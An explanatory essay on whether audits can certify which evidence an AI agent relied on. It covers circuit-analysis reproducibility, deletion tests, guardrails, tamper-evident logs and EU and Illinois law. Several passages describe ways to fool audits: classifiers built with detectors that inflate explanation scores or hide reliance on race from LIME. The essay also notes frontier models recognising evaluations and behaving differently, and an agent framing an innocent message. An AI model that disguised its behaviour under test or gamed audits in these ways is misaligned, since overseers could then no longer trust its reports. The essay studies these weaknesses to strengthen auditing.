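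The plan had 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven discovery methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the preset threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim, like one a company might file with a regulator, about whether the behavior depended mainly on early, middle or late layers and how widely it was spread.

Mahale measured disagreement as the probability that two randomly chosen analyses give different claims:

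$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

*N* is the number of analyses and $n_c$ is the number that produce claim *c*. If ten analyses split 5, 3 and 2 among three claims, *F* is 1 − 28/90, or about 69%. For the 7,561 circuits, *F* was 73.2%. The most common claim (41.1%) was that the behavior was spread widely, mainly in early layers. The second most common (28.5%) was that it depended on a few components, mainly in late layers.

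The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. When Mahale compared which examples each circuit got right, agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The analyses were therefore not finding interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

Mahale proposes a rule for when such evidence is good enough to file. The analyst lists every defensible combination of settings, runs them all and finds the share $\pi^*$ that supports the most common claim. The evidence is "filable" at a tolerance $\alpha$ if

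$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha$$

Even a generous tolerance of 20% requires 80% agreement, about twice the 41.1% observed. The simplest claim in the study, which had only two possible versions, reached 72.9%.

Standardizing the metric helped most, but *F* was still 59.4%. Circuit size mattered more. Mahale's strictest control compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the claim, so the claim referred only to early, middle or late layers. The table compares the discovered circuits with random circuits of the same sizes.

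| Comparison | *F*, discovered circuits | *F*, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same size only | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Same size, with size removed from the claim | 27.1% | 38.2% |

At equal sizes, the discovered circuits agree more than random circuits do, so the discovery methods do better than chance. The discovered circuits look worse than random ones in the first row because that row mixes circuits of different sizes.

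The 27.1% combines two different groups. More than a third of the circuits had at least 5,000 connections, and those of the same size all gave the same claim. Random circuits that large also agree perfectly, because they include every component in the model, so this agreement provides little information about the mechanism. Among smaller circuits, disagreement at each size ranged from 34% to 58% when the claim included size. An auditor would want these smaller circuits, because a circuit that includes every component doesn't narrow down which components matter.

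The study covers one task and one small model from 2019, though Mahale has planned a replication on a second small model. The study also examines how a model performs a task in general, whereas an auditor would compare two particular logs, and that comparison might produce more agreement or less. Its main conclusion fits with earlier work by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, whose software Mahale used. By Mahale's account, they found that scores for how well a circuit reproduces a model's behavior are highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices in how researchers disable the rest of the model.

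The filability rule measures agreement across settings, so a claim could pass and still be false. The result also depends on which settings count as defensible, so a company could pass by listing only similar ones. But auditors could also use the rule for deletion tests, since it isn't specific to circuits. If 19 out of 20 reasonable combinations of removal method and prompt wording show that the refund depended on the order record, $\pi^*$ is 95%.

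### Benchmarks, guarantees and new examples

Defenders of circuit analysis can answer that the field needs common standards, which MIB, a 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods, was built to provide. Mahale cites its developers' argument that comparing methods requires standardized evaluation. But even if a benchmark shows which methods do best on its tasks, it can't make two analysts agree about a new case unless they also use the same settings, and fixing any one of Mahale's seven choices left *F* at 59% or more.

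Other researchers are trying to prove that a circuit has certain properties. Zhang and Wang cite two examples from 2026, including *Certified Circuits*, which offers guarantees of stability. Such a guarantee could solve part of the reproducibility problem, but only for the kinds of variation it covers. A result can also be stable but wrong if the method misses the same backup component every time. By Mahale's account, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) concludes that a behavior need not have a unique explanation under the field's own criteria, so there may be no single right answer to find.

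Investigators can address this more directly by predicting the results of new interventions before running them. Wu and colleagues and Mueller both recommend testing on examples that weren't used to find the explanation. An investigator who thinks the refund agent is the fallback model could find the two pathways using some customers' logs, then predict what freezing and changing them will do for other customers. If the predictions fail, that explanation is wrong, at least for those logs. Correct predictions would rule out a patch that works only for the original customers, but the patch could still be working through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen evaluated their patches on new examples, and the planted pathways still produced most of the successes in the "he" or "she" task.

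### What freezing a pathway still adds

Internal interventions share deletion's problems with unfamiliar inputs, redundancy and the analyst's choices. They are also open to manipulation, since a developer could plant a silent pathway that misleads an auditor's search without changing how the agent behaves. Their advantage over deletion is that an investigator can change one pathway while stopping another from taking over.

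The two refund models show why this advantage can remain even when an intervention puts the network in an unnatural state. With both reports of the lost parcel in the log, the investigator sets the record's signal *R* to 0 and holds the email's signal *E* at its actual value, which is also 0 in the fallback model. No log containing both reports would produce this combination, so the network as a whole is in an unnatural state. But the part that makes the decision receives two zeros, exactly as it does when the log contains neither report.

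The investigator can check this by running a log with neither report, which should also give a refund probability of 0.05. In the model that reads both reports, the intervention leaves *R* at 0 and *E* at 1. These values also occur without intervention when only the email reports a loss.

Compensation is harder to rule out. If the fallback model had a third pathway that took over when *R* changed, the refund would still go ahead, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the model had used both reports. As in a deletion test, a refund that disappears is therefore better evidence than one that survives. The investigator would also need to make a similar change to an unrelated component, to check whether any disturbance of that size stops the refund.

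Nobody appears to have measured how often this test gives the right answer. Mueller suggests building small models that contain overdetermination and pre-emption by design. Running the test on many such models would measure its error rate, which a certificate requires, though the rate might not hold for a large commercial agent.

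## What a safety audit could certify

Besides a known error rate, a certificate needs a precise claim, a result that a second auditor can reproduce, and some protection against a developer who wants a particular outcome. Premise 5 concerns this last requirement and holds that the score cannot change unless what the agent used changes. Researchers have shown that this premise can fail by both raising and lowering the score without such a change.

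### Raising a score

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised a classifier's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on complete texts. They added a small language model that detects whether the input is a complete text, only the words an explanation selected, or the text with those words removed. The classifier answers as usual on a complete text, reports zero confidence in its original answer when the selected words are missing, and reports full confidence when only those words remain.

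In their example, a classifier rates a film review as positive with probability 0.7, and deleting the cited words lowers this to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. With a detector, the same deletion lowers the probability to 0 and raises the score to 0.7, the highest possible. The table shows the actual comprehensiveness scores on film reviews.

| Source of the explanation | Without detector | With detector |
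|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random words explain nothing, yet with the detector they scored higher than LIME's words did without it.

The inflated scores correctly measure how much confidence the altered classifier loses when the words are missing. But the classifier handles complete reviews exactly as before, so the scores are no longer evidence of which words matter in a complete review.

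A developer who trained a refund agent to misbehave when the returns policy is missing would fool a deletion test in the same way, and deleting some other source as a control wouldn't expose this. Changing the policy's limit from 30 days to 14 might, because the log would still look complete and the agent would decide as it usually does.

Training on incomplete texts doesn't solve the problem either. EVAL-X, an earlier metric, scores explanations with a separate model trained on texts with random words masked. Hsia and colleagues obtained the best possible scores on it with explanations that encoded the predicted label.

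### Hiding a source

A developer may instead want a low score for something the model isn't supposed to use. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier that used race alone to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. To hide this, they trained a detector to distinguish real defendants' records from the altered records that explanation methods generate. The disguised classifier used race on real records and a meaningless decoy feature on altered ones.

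LIME then ranked the decoy above race for every defendant in the test set, although the classifier made the same racist decisions. The attack was less effective against SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. It kept race from ranking first for 84% of defendants, and the disguised classifier matched the original's decisions for only 91%.

The attack on LIME worked reliably once the detector's F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, exceeded about 0.8. An auditor could therefore train a detector to tell edited logs from real ones. If it succeeds easily, a developer's detector could too. Failure would give the auditor some reassurance, although the agent might respond to cues that the detector missed.

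Varying the removal method also helps, because classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. An auditor should therefore choose the methods after the developer has handed over the model. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) describes a defense that detects this kind of attack and recovers the features that mattered, but it doesn't cover a developer who disguises the model's behavior only some of the time.

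Language models may be able to recognize a test without a separate detector. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) notes that frontier models can often recognize an evaluation, which undermines the results if they then behave differently. The benchmark measures how well models recognize evaluations and how recognizable each evaluation is. Auditors need the second measurement for deletion tests, because a database lookup with no reply is an obvious sign that someone has edited the log. A model that recognizes a test may still make the same decision, but an auditor can't assume that it will.

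### How many test cases an error rate requires

Suppose auditors try a deletion test on decisions for which they already know what the agent relied on, and every verdict is right. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of *n* correct verdicts in a row would be $0.99^n$. To claim at 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the auditors need enough cases to bring that chance below 5%:

$$0.99^n < 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

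To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, an audit needs 299 cases without an error, or 473 if one verdict is wrong. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes only 59 cases without an error. By the same calculation, the 30 successful repairs out of 30 in the TrajAudit study show only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%.

Even a low error rate can produce many false certificates, because a log contains many sources. Suppose an auditor tests 100 decisions with 23 sources each, and the agent used only one source per decision. A test that detects 90% of the used sources and wrongly flags 1% of the unused ones would flag 90 used sources and 22 unused ones, so about one in five of its positive findings would be wrong. If the auditor wants to certify positive findings, the 299 cases should therefore all be positive findings.

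The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the decisions under audit. Three hundred versions of one refund request, with different names and amounts, are closer to one case than to 300. Resemblance matters because results can differ from one set of cases to another. In *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, Han (2026) gave a language model instructions for diagnosing which rule a team of agents had broken, then removed records that had no bearing on the answer. The diagnosis stayed the same in all 287 valid comparisons on Han's own benchmark, but in only 13 of 28 from a workflow that other developers had built. Han cautions that the tasks differed, so these figures don't measure the size of the gap.

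No one appears to have published a suitable set of cases for agents. Even 299 correct verdicts on honestly trained agents wouldn't show how well the test works against a developer who has added a detector.

### What a second auditor has to find again

Mahale writes that an audit means "two auditors reach the same conclusion", so a certificate has to specify which results should match. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. When Claude Sonnet 4 handled simulated data problems three times each, all three decisions matched in 84% of cases, but the sequence of tools matched in only 26%. In one case, all three runs ended with a decision to quarantine a record with a negative price, but only one called the tool for alerting a human.

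The software can also make decisions appear to match. The program recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a valid decision in the agent's output, and the logs don't show when this happened. An auditor who saw only three "quarantine" labels couldn't tell whether the agent had chosen quarantine each time or the program had failed to read its output.

Whether an agent looks consistent also depends on the number of runs. If it gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, and eight runs about 43% of the time. Two auditors who run the same agent a different number of times could therefore disagree about whether it is consistent. For a deletion test, they should agree in advance on the number of runs and on how closely the two measured drops must match. They would also need a rule for combining removal methods, and Mahale's filability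 criterion could serve as one.

### Claims that the results support

Han allows three verdicts on whether a team of agents broke a rule. A violation is "supported" if every complete account of the run that fits the records includes it, "ruled out" if none does, and "unknown" otherwise. The same standard works for deletion tests. A score of zero fits both an agent that ignored the order record and one that used it but could have relied on another report instead, so the verdict on use is "unknown".

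| Result | What the auditor can claim | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Large drop with every removal method, little change in the controls | The agent would probably not have acted without this source | Whether it also needed other sources |
| The same, and changing the source's content changes the decision | The decision depended on what the source reported | Whether the agent also drew on sources it didn't need |
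| No drop | The agent would probably have acted without this source | Whether it used the source |
| No drop for either of two sources, large drop without both | The agent needed at least one of them | Which one it used |
| Removal methods disagree | Only the separate results | Whether the source made a difference |

The claims in the middle column also hold only if the replay is faithful and no tricks like those of Hsia and Slack are involved. For the refund agent with a single report of the lost parcel, a finding could read: "We reran the agent 100 times with the order record and 100 times without it. It issued the refund 95 times with the record and 5 times without it. Two other ways of removing the record gave similar results, and removing an unrelated record had no effect. The agent would probably not have issued this refund without the order record." This finding would be a certificate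 if the procedure had a measured error rate. Otherwise it is a test report, which may still be good enough for an operator deciding what to fix.

### A guardrail that cites its evidence

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) bases a stronger claim on deletion scores. Its guardrail model, ARBITER, screens users' prompts before another model answers them. ARBITER writes one argument that the prompt is safe and another that it is unsafe, compares them, and gives a verdict. If the verdict is "unsafe", it also lists the phrases responsible.

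For nine combinations of training and test data, the researchers took prompts that ARBITER had correctly called unsafe, deleted the listed phrases and ran the whole procedure again. The average probability of "unsafe" started at 0.99 and fell by between 0.439 and 0.808 when they deleted every listed phrase. They concluded that the phrases are faithful explanations and that the model relied on them.

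Parts of this test are sound. Because ARBITER wrote new arguments each time, the scores include any influence the phrases had through its reasoning. The probability also fell further with each additional phrase in all nine combinations.

But Islam and colleagues report no comparison with deleting other phrases of the same length, so some of the drop may come from damage to the prompt. They report only one way of removing the phrases. They also don't measure sufficiency, so a list could omit something the verdict depended on. If a prompt asks how to kill a neighbor, deleting either "kill" or "neighbor" could make it harmless. A list with only one of the two words would score well even if the guardrail needed both to flag the prompt.

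The averages also don't show how often the explanations failed. For the version trained and tested on a dataset called WildGuardMix, the average probability of "unsafe" was still 0.561 after the researchers deleted every listed phrase. In many of those prompts, something else must have been enough to produce the verdict, possibly another harmful phrase that ARBITER should have listed.

The study therefore supports the claim that deleting the listed phrases usually makes ARBITER much less likely to call a harmful prompt unsafe. It doesn't support certifying any particular verdict. It also leaves out the verdicts that users would be most likely to challenge, in which ARBITER wrongly called a harmless prompt unsafe.

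### Withholding a source

An operator who never gives the agent the courier's email can certify that the agent didn't use it, which no deletion test can establish. This holds if no other source repeats the email's content, the agent can't fetch it with a tool, and the model didn't learn it in training. The agent's reaction to a shorter log is no longer a source of error, because the agent made its actual decision from that log. However, the agent may make a worse decision without the email, and the operator has to choose to withhold it beforehand instead of investigating the decision afterwards.

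Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, automate the choice of what to withhold. They want to prevent cases like one in which GPT-3.5 had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the woman, and still preferred the woman when researchers swapped the candidates' genders, but its explanations never mentioned gender. Their method has four steps:

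1. A second model lists the separate pieces of information in the question.
2. The main model answers the question and explains its answer, and the second model checks which pieces the explanation credits.
3. The second model deletes every piece that the explanation didn't credit.
4. The main model answers the shortened question in a new session, and the user receives only this answer and its explanation.

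Luo and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions where a planted hint had changed the model's answer. They compared how strongly each piece of information affected the answer with how often the explanations credited it. The correlation rose from 0.274 to 0.873 for a Qwen model and from 0.335 to 0.924 for a Gemma model.

The procedure guarantees that the final explanation omits nothing that influenced the answer, provided that the second model makes no mistakes and the main model credits the same information both times. Even then, the guarantee covers only the final session. The main model saw the candidates' genders in the first session, and its explanation determined which facts reached the second. If it had credited only facts that favored the woman, gender could still have affected the outcome through that selection. In the experiments, hints that the explanations hadn't credited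 had almost no effect on the final answers, so this indirect influence may be small in practice.

The guarantee also doesn't establish that the model used all the evidence it credited. And the method replaces the original answer, so an auditor can't use the method to find out why an agent took a past action, such as issuing a refund.

### Tamper-evident logs

Claims about what an agent received depend on an accurate log. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes such a log for teams of software agents and robots. Each message carries its author's digital signature and a list of the earlier messages it acts on. At regular intervals, the system publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the new messages, linked to the previous fingerprint, so anyone can detect later alterations.

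Such a log can prove that the refund agent received the order record before it acted and that nobody has changed the record since, but not that the record influenced the refund. Han makes the same distinction: "access is not use". Du and Chen treat a message's list of earlier messages as its author's statement about why it acted. But when the author is a language model, a signed list is no more reliable than the citations that Wallat and colleagues tested.

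Audita therefore also reruns the incident without the suspected cause and checks that the risk of the bad outcome falls. This check is exact only if every component can be rerun exactly; otherwise it is statistical. Du and Chen also assume that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel and that nobody steals a signing key.

Even a perfect replay can be misleading. Du and Chen describe a malicious agent that gives a harmful command only when an innocent colleague's message is present, and cites that message. Every signature is valid, and the replay correctly shows that the harm wouldn't have happened without the innocent message. Their system therefore blames an agent only if that agent also broke a rule that applied to it. An agent could frame a document in the same way, by issuing improper refunds only when a particular policy is in its log. A deletion test would trace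 those refunds to the policy, even if nothing in the policy permitted them.

Logs are more conclusive about sources that an agent never received. If the log is complete and the recorded channel was the only way to reach the agent, the absence of the courier's email from the log shows that the agent didn't use it. The auditor has to establish that the log is complete because, as Han points out, a missing record doesn't show that nothing happened.

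### What the law requires

Three sets of legal duties bear on this kind of audit.

| Law | Applies from | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Organizations that use certain high-risk systems must explain decisions to the people affected |
| EU AI Act, Articles 11 and 12 and Annex IV | 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III | Providers must document their systems and keep records of events |
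| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, audit duty | 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year |

None of them prescribes a deletion test.

Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) reproduces the first provision from the EU's Official Journal. It covers decisions that an organization bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. Ordinary refund decisions would probably fall outside this provision, but a refused loan could qualify because Annex III includes systems for assessing creditworthiness.

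A bank could use a deletion test to support such an explanation, for example by showing that its agent would probably have approved the loan without the reported default. Article 86 doesn't specify how the bank must establish this or how certain it must be.

Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Article 12 requires record-keeping. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including "the general logic of the AI system" and an assessment of the technical measures that help people interpret its outputs. Both of these items describe the system as a whole, so a provider could meet the requirements without testing which evidence any individual decision relied on. Article 12's records are closer to what an auditor needs, because a replay depends on them.

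These duties were to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and national oversight. Systems already on the market by the new date will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. As Mahale points out, people can already demand an explanation, but the duty to keep the records that could support one does not apply for another year. It is debatable how far Article 86 binds anyone yet, because the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is among the postponed provisions.

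The same regulation gives the EU's AI Office some powers that an audit of evidence would need. For systems it supervises, the Office can order companies to provide access and explanations, require them to retain data, and appoint independent auditors. With access to a model's weights, those auditors could run internal tests as well as deletion tests.

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The bill as passed by the legislature, summarized in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), requires each company to publish a framework for catastrophic risks that covers its risk assessments, safeguards, cybersecurity and internal use of its models. The auditor checks whether the company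 complies with the law and doesn't have to explain individual agent actions. If a company committed in its framework to tracing its agents' most serious actions to their sources, an auditor would have a reason to ask how it does so and how often its method is wrong.
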